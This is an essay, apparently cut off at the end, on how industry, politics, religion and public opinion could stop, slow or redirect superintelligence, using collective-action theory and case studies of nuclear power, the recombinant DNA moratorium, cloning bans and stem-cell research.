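# Social and institutional obstacles to superintelligence: industry, politics, religion and public scepticism

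## How society can stop, slow or redirect a technology

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival mostly deal with engineering, such as the computing power and algorithms it needs and how many years it will take to build. But society also affects the outcome. Unions bargain over machines, neighbours fight building permits, churches shape their members' views, legislatures pass laws and investors lose confidence. A machine that engineers know how to build may therefore arrive decades late, take a form its designers did not intend, or never be built.

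As of October 2026, nobody has publicly shown a superintelligent system. The closest are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which can already converse, write and program. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), names seven American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and a handful of others as the leaders in AI research, backed by banks, venture capital and defence agencies. The list is more reliable as a guide to which companies have the money than to which have the best models. OpenAI, which he counts among the current leaders, grew with funding from technology companies and from entrepreneurs who had made money in the dot-com years. In China, the state devotes vast resources to AI research, partly for military purposes.

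Resistance can prohibit a technology, slow it or redirect it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples of all three in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era by prohibiting them. Mechanised sawmills came to England centuries late because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, redirected its computing research, dropping a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moving the money to applied work such as modelling nuclear explosions.

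People often overlook redirection because they assume every objector opposes all change. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997) describes a common situation in which two new techniques could replace an old one, and the market would choose one but a group uses politics to get the other. His example is the campaign for "soft" energy technology, whose advocates wanted a different kind of innovation.

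A restriction may also just displace an activity, moving it to a place or an actor that the restriction does not reach. Mokyr quotes the historian Eric Jones, who thought the Indian caste system could brake growth but could not "switch off a motor located somewhere else in society". Many people think restraint in AI is pointless because careful developers who stop would leave the field to careless ones. But displacement still slows the work if it moves to people with less money or fewer specialists.

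### Who blocks, and why they sometimes win

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of why small groups beat large ones. Suppose a new machine costs 1,000 workers £10,000 a year each and saves 20 million customers £1 a year each. The customers gain £20 million in total and the workers lose £10 million, so on a simple count society should want the machine. But a worker with £10,000 at stake will pay dues, go to meetings and march, while no customer will write a letter for £1. It is also hard for the customers to organise, because each gets the saving whether or not he helped to win it, so each leaves the work to others. The workers are tempted to do the same, but in a trade of a thousand people the others notice who stayed at home.

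Olson's argument implies that small groups with much at stake have an advantage, whether they resist a technology or promote it. The companies that build frontier models are such a group. The general risks of superintelligence would fall on everyone, which puts the public in the position of the customers with £1 each at stake. One would therefore expect loud opposition from particular trades and towns, and much less from the public at large, even if it is worried.

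Losers take the fight into politics because the market gives them so little to fight with. A buyer can support a new technique by paying for it. A person who dislikes it can only decline to buy, which counts the same as indifference and has no effect on what anyone else does. Mokyr's way of putting this is that markets cut off preferences at zero. He then writes the social decision about a new technique as a weighted sum:

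$$G = \alpha G_M + \beta G_D + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,G_V$$

Here $G_M$ is the market's decision, in which people's influence depends on how much they spend. $G_D$ is the decision of an authorised few, which for Mokyr can mean a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator or a violent mob. $G_V$ is the result of a referendum with one vote per person. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the shares of decisions made by the market and by the authorised few, and referendums decide the rest. When $\alpha$ is 1, politics has no influence. People therefore dispute first the weights, such as whether a technique should need a licence, and then the technique itself. Mokyr expects the market's share to shrink when a technology needs public money, affects third parties, or raises doubts about health and safety, and advanced AI arguably does all three.

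Most of the bodies inside $G_D$ are what political scientists call veto points, places in a decision process where one actor can stop a project. Mokyr's sum combines the arenas, but a project often has to pass through several in a row. Suppose a plan needs five separate approvals and has a 90 per cent chance at each. If the chances are independent, it gets all five only 59 per cent of the time. If each approval takes a year and an appeal adds another, the builder also pays interest on land and equipment throughout. Objectors who would lose any straight vote can still delay the project, and a delayed project may be scaled back or abandoned.

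Determined people can also get round a veto point inside an organisation by interesting someone higher up. Mokyr retells how the US Navy resisted continuous-aim firing, a better method of gunnery, in the first decade of the twentieth century. The resistance ended when the officer who championed the method went over his superiors' heads and wrote to President Roosevelt.

A group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the proceeds, so its decision to block needs explaining. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Daron Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains it by a "political replacement effect", in which innovation can erode the advantages that keep an elite in office, and an elite that loses office can no longer collect the tax. In the paper's model, rulers seldom block innovation when they face fierce political competition or when they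 are so entrenched that nothing threatens them. Rulers between these extremes block it because they are secure enough to keep power while doing so but still fear that innovation could remove them from office.

According to Jedlička, the current US administration regards leadership in AI as critical to the country's military dominance. A government that expects a technology to strengthen it need not fear being replaced, so the theory gives little reason to expect national leaders to obstruct AI while they hold this view.

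In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr names two sources of resistance, vested interests whose assets a new technique endangers and intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle. He argues in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) that resistance can be rational and even a socially useful source of stability. His 1997 paper offers American aviation after the First World War as a case where more resistance might have helped, because manufacturers changed their models so often that a cheap standard aeroplane probably came later than it needed to. Calestous Juma, a scholar of technology policy, argues in his 2016 book of the same main title that people fight an innovation when they expect it to take away income, standing or a way of life, and that newness alone bothers them much less. One of his cases is margarine, which American dairy interests, a small group of the kind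 Olson described, fought with taxes and labelling laws.

### The claim that nobody can stop a useful technology

A popular opposing view is that resistance is futile, because somebody will build any technology that is useful enough. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, sets out this reasoning in *The Artilect War*, which he wrote while directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far above the human level. He presents the supporters of artilects as relying on human curiosity, the economic momentum of what will be the world's largest industry, and rival defence ministries that cannot let each other get ahead. In his account, godlike machines will be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it".

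A forecast that a technology will be developed is partly a forecast about people's choices, which could go the other way. Jedlička criticises recent scenarios of AI catastrophe as technologically deterministic because they treat technology as developing more or less by its own logic while society adapts. He singles out one model of runaway AI progress that assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, and argues that real societies also supply negative feedback. He borrows an image from the historian of war Alex Roland, who says that an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it.

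*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of "transformative AGI", defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. (A superintelligence could be too expensive to meet this definition.) They give a 70 per cent chance that human regulation does not derail the project by 2043, and a 90 per cent chance that AI itself causes no such delay, for instance by warning its makers to slow down. Together these imply a 37 per cent chance of a deliberate slowdown. The figures are based on judgement rather than data, and the overall estimate of 0.4 per cent is low mostly because of hardware and software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect regulation to become much more likely as AI succeeds, so the usefulness that creates momentum in the inevitability argument would create opposition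 as well, because people will feel that their jobs and futures are unsafe.

History offers a better test than either, and Maas's survey attempts one. Some of his cases are weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, with 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. His civilian cases include OGAS, an early relative of the internet that a Soviet committee stopped, and French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. In many of these cases, people at the time had thought the technology was inevitable.

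Maas thinks, with good reason, that the true number of cases is higher. The list includes only documented cases, and people remember weapons that armies used and arms treaties that failed much better than weapons nobody built. Observers also tend to explain away the restraint they do know about. When a state drops a promising technology out of caution, they assume that the technology would never have worked, since otherwise the state would have raced to build it, and by that reasoning no case could ever count as restraint.

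Perhaps many of these technologies, however, were not worth pursuing. Maas grants that in some cases the people who stopped the work thought the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant; nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk. Several of his delays involve no resistance. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century partly because American drivers considered petrol cars more manly. An entry on the list supports the case for restraint only if the technology would have been worthwhile, somebody with resources wanted it, and an objection made the difference. Fewer entries meet these conditions. The sawmills probably do, and so do some of the nuclear programmes, although most states gave up only their own copy of a technology that other states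 kept, which offers little reassurance if a single builder of superintelligence is enough to create the danger.

There is also no count of all useful technologies, so the share that people manage to stop can't be calculated from a list of abandoned technologies or from an optimist's list of those that went ahead.

Some useful technologies can be stopped, then, but one that earns money at every stage of its development and has many competing owners is very hard to stop for good. Maas more or less accepts this. He thinks three features helped past restraint: long development paths with an uncertain payoff and no profitable use along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds these absent or weaker in AI. He was writing in August 2022, however, and public aversion can change faster than the other two.

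### Predictions that people would refuse thinking machines

Writers predicted a fight over intelligent machines long before any existed. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants and would in time rule over humanity, perhaps quite kindly, as people rule over horses and dogs. He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He wrote that any objection that this was impossible proved that human servitude had already begun.

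Butler may not have meant the programme literally. His novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew partly out of the letter, contains a similar call to halt all mechanical progress. According to the article *Mocking AI Panic*, this call ridicules the opponents of the machine age, and Alan Turing later followed Butler in making fun of such fears. Even if the letter is also satire, it makes a serious point about timing. The more a society depends on a technology, the harder it is to give up, so refusal is easiest early on, when hardly anyone sees a reason for it.

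In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted great opposition to building intelligent machines. He expected it from religion, unless tolerance had advanced a good way since Galileo, and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. His prediction fits Olson's theory rather well, since clergy and professionals are both organised and both have a position to lose.

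De Garis expected far worse. He had argued since *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) that twenty-first-century politics would be dominated by the question of which species should be dominant. In *The Artilect War* he divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. They form political parties, and then people begin assassinating company heads and burning robot factories. Finally the Terrans strike first, because they know that once artilects exist it will be too late, and the war kills billions. De Garis extrapolates the death toll from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, and three data points are too few to give the estimate any weight. His informal polls of lecture audiences are a little more interesting, although people who attend a talk about godlike machines are hardly a random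 sample. Even they split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60 on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination.

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that moral stigma could delay AI without a war or a law. He expects AI to offend people through lost jobs, sexual applications and violence, until they come to regard building it as evil. The stigma would then spread to anyone associated with the work. Researchers would leave for fields their families can respect, investors would sell, and landlords, banks and cloud providers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would follow once the public was willing to enforce them, as he thinks happened with human cloning. He thought a backlash strong enough to delay general AI was fairly likely by 2043.

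One objection to Miller's argument is that people have moralised about video games and the internet for decades without coming close to a ban, and AI offers investors far larger rewards. Miller replies that stigma stifled research on intelligence and behaviour genetics even though it also promised great benefits. The comparison is weak because those academic fields depend on universities and grants, whereas an AI company with paying customers can keep growing after losing academics' respect. Miller himself is very uncertain whether moral feeling can become organised on a global scale. But his argument points to a gap in the theory of veto points, because enough individual refusals by people who hold no office could deprive a project of the support it needs, even if every official body had approved it.

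### Four questions for any case

We can learn more about how society can stop, slow or redirect a technology from actual cases than from predictions. For each case, we can ask who resisted, through which veto point, with what effect, and for how long.

Knowing who resisted a technology shows whether a small group with much to lose or a broad public was responsible for the outcome. Looking for the veto point, the place where the project was stopped, guards against the selection problem, because if nobody can name one, the project may simply have run out of customers. Resistance can prohibit, delay or redirect a technology, and in every case one has to check whether the activity carried on elsewhere. Duration matters because resistance can collapse suddenly. Mokyr compares it to a dam, in which the established technique holds new ideas back, sometimes for a very long time, and when the dam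 breaks the flood of innovation may be unstoppable for a while.

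## Nuclear power: growth slowed by cost, rules and protest

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine. The first commercial station in the United States opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and by the late 1960s many utilities and governments expected reactors to become the main source of electricity. American utilities ordered 217 reactors between 1966 and 1974, but they cancelled nearly half of all the reactors they ever ordered. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that no construction of new reactors began there between 1977 and 2013. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Austria built one but never switched it on. France uses much the same technology and gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors.

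### Why American utilities stopped ordering

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though people often date the industry's decline from that accident. The table below combines orders and cancellations from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* with construction costs from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008). The costs are for plants begun in the years shown, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

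| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Projected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | – | – |
| 1966–67 | 49 | 0 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 25 | 0 | $741 | $2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 35 | 0 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 80 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 32 | 22 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 7 | 11 | $1,630 | $4,377 |
| 1978–2003 | 2 | 84 | – | – |

Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice what their owners had projected, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times the projection. The small fall at the end of the series is based on five reactors, and CBO's data exclude any plant still unfinished in 1986, so the later figures are probably too low. By the end of 1978, utilities had cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel.

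Some of the rise in reactor costs had nothing to do with nuclear politics. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report from March 1968 that showed reactor costs already rising, in part because every kind of power plant was becoming more expensive. The Three Mile Island accident then raised costs further. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that plants under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times those of plants finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Part of that gap must reflect the older trend, since most of the plants under construction at the time had also been started later.

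Slowing growth in demand was the other main problem. Utilities had placed their orders when American electricity use was doubling roughly every ten years. It grew by only 50 per cent in the 1970s and 35 per cent in the 1980s, according to *United States of America*, a country profile from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A utility facing high interest rates and no buyers for the power would often do better to abandon a half-built reactor. Cancellations peaked at 18 in 1982, during a recession.

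### How objectors lost the hearings and still delayed the plants

An American reactor needed a permit before construction and a separate licence before operation. *Impact of Public Policy and Societal Risk Perception* (2012), an article in a construction-management journal, argues that this arrangement let public fear of operating reactors affect plants still under construction, because regulators could change the requirements between the two steps. They often did, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Roger Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a count of the official guides to acceptable design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

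Local objectors to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements, and licensing stopped for 18 months. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, applications pending at the time took 40, and later ones took 33. Review times were already climbing in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't account for the whole increase.

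Opponents rarely won their arguments at construction hearings. An earlier study that Benson builds on, by Linda Cohen (1979), found that officials had rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet hearings with an objection about accidents ran 11.2 months longer than others in the same year, and those with an objection about environmental statements ran 6.4 months longer. Procedural manoeuvres had no measurable effect. Cohen concluded that the delay came mostly from the regulator's own doubts about reactor safety, and that objectors prolonged hearings when they raised a question the regulator couldn't yet answer. "We were gnats flying around the giant's head," said an anti-nuclear lawyer from Ohio, quoted by Benson, who thought even this conclusion overstated the objectors' influence.

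*Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the opposite view. It blames activists and the rules they inspired, and reports that activists challenged 73 per cent of licence applications over one period. That figure does not show how much effect the challenges had.

State governments had more power than protesters. Benson finds that reactors took longer to get an operating licence where the state was more involved in the proceedings. By the 1980s some states were refusing to help with the emergency planning required before a plant could open. Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island, received its full licence in April 1989 and closed two months later without selling power commercially.

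The delays may also have made reactors somewhat safer. In Benson's data, reactors whose operating licences took 1 per cent longer later reported about 0.4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents a month, though he says his method can't prove that the longer licensing was the cause.

Protesters stopped a few early projects, such as the plant planned at Bodega Bay, California, which the utility dropped in 1964. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* describes later groups that chose direct action at the sites over elections and lobbying. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. One of the two reactors planned there still opened in 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt.

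### How much of the cost came from regulation

The most careful attempt to divide up the cost increase is by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They took a standard Westinghouse reactor design and split the cost of a plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of labour. The share of the total increase due to account $i$ is its own increase divided by everyone's:

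$$\Delta c_i = \frac{c_{i,2}-c_{i,1}}{\sum_{j} c_{j,2}-\sum_{j} c_{j,1}}$$

Here $c_{i,1}$ and $c_{i,2}$ are the costs of that account in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Pielke treats this as evidence against regulation, since engineers had to redesign plants whenever the rules changed. But indirect costs also include the cost of badly run sites. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools and materials or getting in each other's way.

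Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled in detail the cost of the containment building, the sealed steel and concrete shell around the reactor. That cost depends on the volume of each material, its price, and the wages paid per cubic metre installed. The researchers then used patents, papers and site records to assign each change to a cause. They attribute about 30 per cent of the cost increase over 1976–2017 to interruptions for safety inspection and quality control, about 40 per cent to other declines in performance on site, and about 30 per cent to research and redesign.

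The 30 per cent for safety is a minimum, because some of the redesign was also for safety. But the figure covers a structure whose direct costs were only 3 or 4 per cent of the plant's, and four fifths of the increase came after 1987, long after utilities had stopped ordering. The study therefore makes it hard to blame regulation for everything, and it leaves regulation's share in the 1970s quite uncertain. Costs and weak demand seem to explain the end of ordering better than protest does. Regulation seems to have added a lot to those costs, and protest seems to have worked mainly through regulation.

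### Austria's veto at the ballot box

Public opposition, rather than cost, kept Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant from opening. Austria began building the reactor, of about 700 megawatts, on the Danube north-west of Vienna in 1972, and it was ready to run by 1978. Opposition had grown during construction, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum that he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted against opening the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Within weeks parliament prohibited nuclear power stations.

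The vote was partly about Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power a reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won an absolute majority the next year. In the western province of Vorarlberg, where people had been fighting a planned Swiss reactor across the border, about 84 per cent voted no. The result was so narrow that either Kreisky's hint or the opposition in Vorarlberg could have decided it.

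Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted almost 48 years, even though the majority behind it was accidental. After Chernobyl in 1986 nobody could seriously propose opening the nuclear plant, and in 1999 Austria wrote its non-nuclear status into constitutional law. The ban was easy to keep because Austria has plenty of hydropower and built a coal plant close by. Austria also imports electricity from neighbours that run reactors, so some of the nuclear generation moved abroad.

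### Germany and France

In West Germany, opponents occupied the building site at Wyhl, near the French border, in 1975, and an administrative court halted the work. The utility never built the plant. The movement helped found the Green party, which kept up the objections to nuclear power in parliament for decades. The party entered the national government in 1998 and secured a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima reactors in Japan melted down in March 2011 and objections to nuclear power gained majority support. It shut eight of the country's 17 reactors and set a final date for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

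French opponents were numerous too, but centralised government gave them fewer ways to block reactors. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the main building programme in March 1974 without a vote in parliament. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered the reactors, and France had no state governments or independent local utilities that could refuse them. A demonstrator died in 1977 during a protest at the Creys-Malville reactor site, but construction continued. Opponents did win at Plogoff in Brittany, because centralisation also allowed a new president, François Mitterrand, to cancel the project in 1981.

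France also had strong reasons to persist, since it had little oil or gas of its own and oil prices had just quadrupled. Because EDF bought the same design repeatedly, its builders finished the 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, by Pielke's account, while American plants begun in the late 1970s often took 150 to 200. Economists dispute how well France controlled its costs. Lovering and colleagues report fairly modest increases and see no inherent tendency for reactors to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that overnight costs leave out the interest that accumulates during long projects, and that the French data have problems which Lovering's team ignored.

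### The revival

Public opinion has since moved in favour of nuclear power. The Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2020. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that told the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law the same month, though Germany has not reopened any of its closed reactors.

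AI is part of the reason for the renewed interest in nuclear power. Data centres run day and night, and their owners want a steady supply of low-carbon power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of its output so that the owner would restart it. Meta signed agreements with three nuclear companies in January 2026. The industry lacked such large, wealthy buyers in the late 1970s.

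A country can regain permission to build reactors faster than it regains the ability to build them. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only US reactors both started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke, drawing on an Energy Department review, attributes the overrun partly to a workforce that had not built a reactor in 30 years. Unit 4 went better than Unit 3, so the skills can be regained. Still, a long halt can continue after the opposition that helped cause it has faded, because specialists retire and suppliers move to other work.

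### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most deal with bombs, treaties and rivalry between states. A smaller, quite optimistic group covers the regulation of nuclear power. These works recommend a strong regulator and a requirement that developers show their systems are safe before they proceed. The American regulator they praise oversaw a collapse in reactor orders, which is a warning for people who want AI to develop quickly, though people who want to slow it may find it encouraging.

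AI faces some of the same obstacles as nuclear power. The largest data centres are as hard to hide as power stations, and neighbours already protest against them. Fear of catastrophe can also spread from one site to a whole industry, as it did in Germany after Fukushima, so an accident at one AI company could bring restrictions on all of them. Rules introduced after a developer has committed its money could be as costly as they were for half-built reactors, although there is less time for rules to change during a training run, which takes months.

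AI companies can earn money from their product much sooner than nuclear plant owners could. The American plants that were unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took 12 years on average to reach commercial operation, and earned nothing until then. An AI company can sell access to a model soon after training it, and use the income to pay for the next model and for legal costs. Nuclear power was also easier to replace, because coal, gas or dams could supply the same electricity. Austrians still had electricity after voting against nuclear power. If superintelligence could do what nothing else can, a country that refused it would give up much more, or would at least believe so.

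Hatz also notes that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Many of the proposals she reviews would therefore control advanced chips the way governments control uranium. The comparison is reasonable during training, which requires many chips in a few known places. But unlike a reactor such as Zwentendorf, which stays where it was built, a trained model is a file, and a stolen or published copy can run on other people's machines.

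## Human cloning and inherited gene editing: a prohibition that has mostly held

Genetics researchers called the first halt to their own work, whereas the opponents of nuclear power mostly came from outside the industry. In the early 1970s, geneticists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to use this method to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after other biologists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

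### The pause of 1974

Three years later Berg asked other scientists to wait too. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a one-page letter in *Science*, called for a moratorium on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal tumour viruses. The eleven signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, wanted the moratorium to last until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards.

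Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The library calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *DOOMSDAY* mentions a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

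The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as the feared accidents did not happen.

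Work resumed partly because the organisers had always wanted it to. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), they admitted that the technique had no practical application yet, but they expected significant ones. The pause was also easy to keep because it was short and narrow, it affected few laboratories, and no company was yet selling anything made with the technique. The AI companies that have paused some of their own work, by contrast, have customers waiting. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop for long enough to write safety rules, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something valuable for good.

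### Dolly and the bans on cloning

The Asilomar organisers kept the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The subject became urgent in February 1997, when scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly, a lamb cloned from an adult sheep. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with an udder cell, and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. It took 277 fused eggs to produce one lamb. Anyone who tried this with people could expect many miscarriages and probably some badly damaged babies.

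The same procedure has two possible uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor puts the embryo into a womb so that a child will be born. In research cloning, a scientist destroys the embryo after a few days to obtain its cells. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed bitterly about research cloning.

President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks of the announcement. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a protocol for signature that forbids creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". It was the first binding international ban, though it applies only to countries that ratify it. The drafters let each country define "human being" so that states with different views of the embryo could sign it. Britain did not sign,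 but it passed its own ban in 2001, less than three weeks after a court found a gap in its existing law, and continued to license research cloning.

The United Nations could not reach a similar compromise. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and many mainly Catholic countries wanted it to forbid research cloning too. In 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Countries with active stem-cell programmes, including Britain, voted against it. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning would probably have passed easily, but many of the governments most opposed to cloning would not accept one.

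### Why Congress never passed a ban

The same disagreement stopped legislation in the United States, where about nine in ten people told pollsters that cloning humans was wrong. The House of Representatives voted to ban both kinds of cloning in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, by 241 to 155. Supporters of medical research blocked the ban in the Senate, where a bill generally needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome determined opposition. They offered to ban only reproductive cloning, but opponents of abortion refused. They argued that a law allowing scientists to create a cloned embryo but forbidding anyone to implant it would require the embryo to be destroyed. A narrow bill of this kind failed in the House in 2007, by 204 to 213.

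Each side preferred no law to the other's, and waiting carried little risk because nobody seemed close to cloning a baby. Other restrictions partly filled the gap. Several states passed bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical trials, said in 1998 that nobody could attempt human cloning without its permission. A company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence.

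The absence of cloned children is weak evidence that prohibition works, though, because cloning was also difficult and few people wanted it. When Chinese researchers first cloned monkeys using the method that produced Dolly the sheep, in 2018, their attempts with adult cells led to 22 pregnancies but only two live births, and both infants soon died.

### From embryos to reprogrammed cells

The dispute over embryos had a larger effect on stem-cell research. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo a few days old, which the Catholic Church and many evangelical Protestants regard as killing a human being. Congress had already forbidden federal funding for research that destroys embryos, in a clause it has attached to spending bills every year since 1996. In August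 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding, but only for work on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed.

These limits applied to federal funding, so some of the research moved to other funders. Californians voted in 2004 to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell science, and Britain and Singapore tried to recruit American researchers. The limits also made a substitute more valuable, because anyone who could produce equivalent cells without an embryo would gain access to federal grants and avoid the moral argument. In 2005 Bush's bioethics council published a report on four possible ways to do this, including turning adult cells back into something like embryonic ones.

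Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi managed this in Kyoto the next year. They chose 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and inserted them all into mouse skin cells, a few of which began to behave like embryonic cells. They then left out one gene at a time and found that four were enough. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that made Dolly, gave up his plans for research cloning in favour of the new method. Much of the money and talent that might have gone into perfecting human cloning went into reprogramming instead.

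The religious and political limits probably contributed to the discovery. Yamanaka said that looking at an embryo in a friend's fertility clinic reminded him of his daughters and made him want an alternative to using embryos. Japan also required two rounds of approval for work on human embryonic cells, which gave its scientists a practical reason to avoid them.

But Bush's limits did not apply in Kyoto, and Yamanaka had Japanese government grants. Cells made from a patient's own skin also had a medical attraction, because they should be less likely to provoke rejection. The discovery also depended on the research that objectors wanted to stop. Dolly, and John Gurdon's cloned frogs before her, had shown that an adult cell's genes could be reset. Many of Yamanaka's 24 candidates came from studies of embryonic stem cells, and he needed those cells as a standard for judging his own. A strict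 worldwide ban in 1998 might well have delayed him. The limits probably influenced which problem people chose, and how eagerly they took up the answer, more than whether anyone could find it.

### He Jiankui and the test of the norm

Gene editing gave people a more plausible reason to alter an embryo. CRISPR, a technique from 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell changes the sequence there as it repairs the cut. Doctors already use it on patients' blood or liver cells, and patients don't pass those changes on to their children. A change to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it.

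In 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies helped to organise a summit on human gene editing. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers supported laboratory research but wanted no edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. A press summary in the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists in most or all countries would accept the academies' moral authority, as they had after Asilomar.

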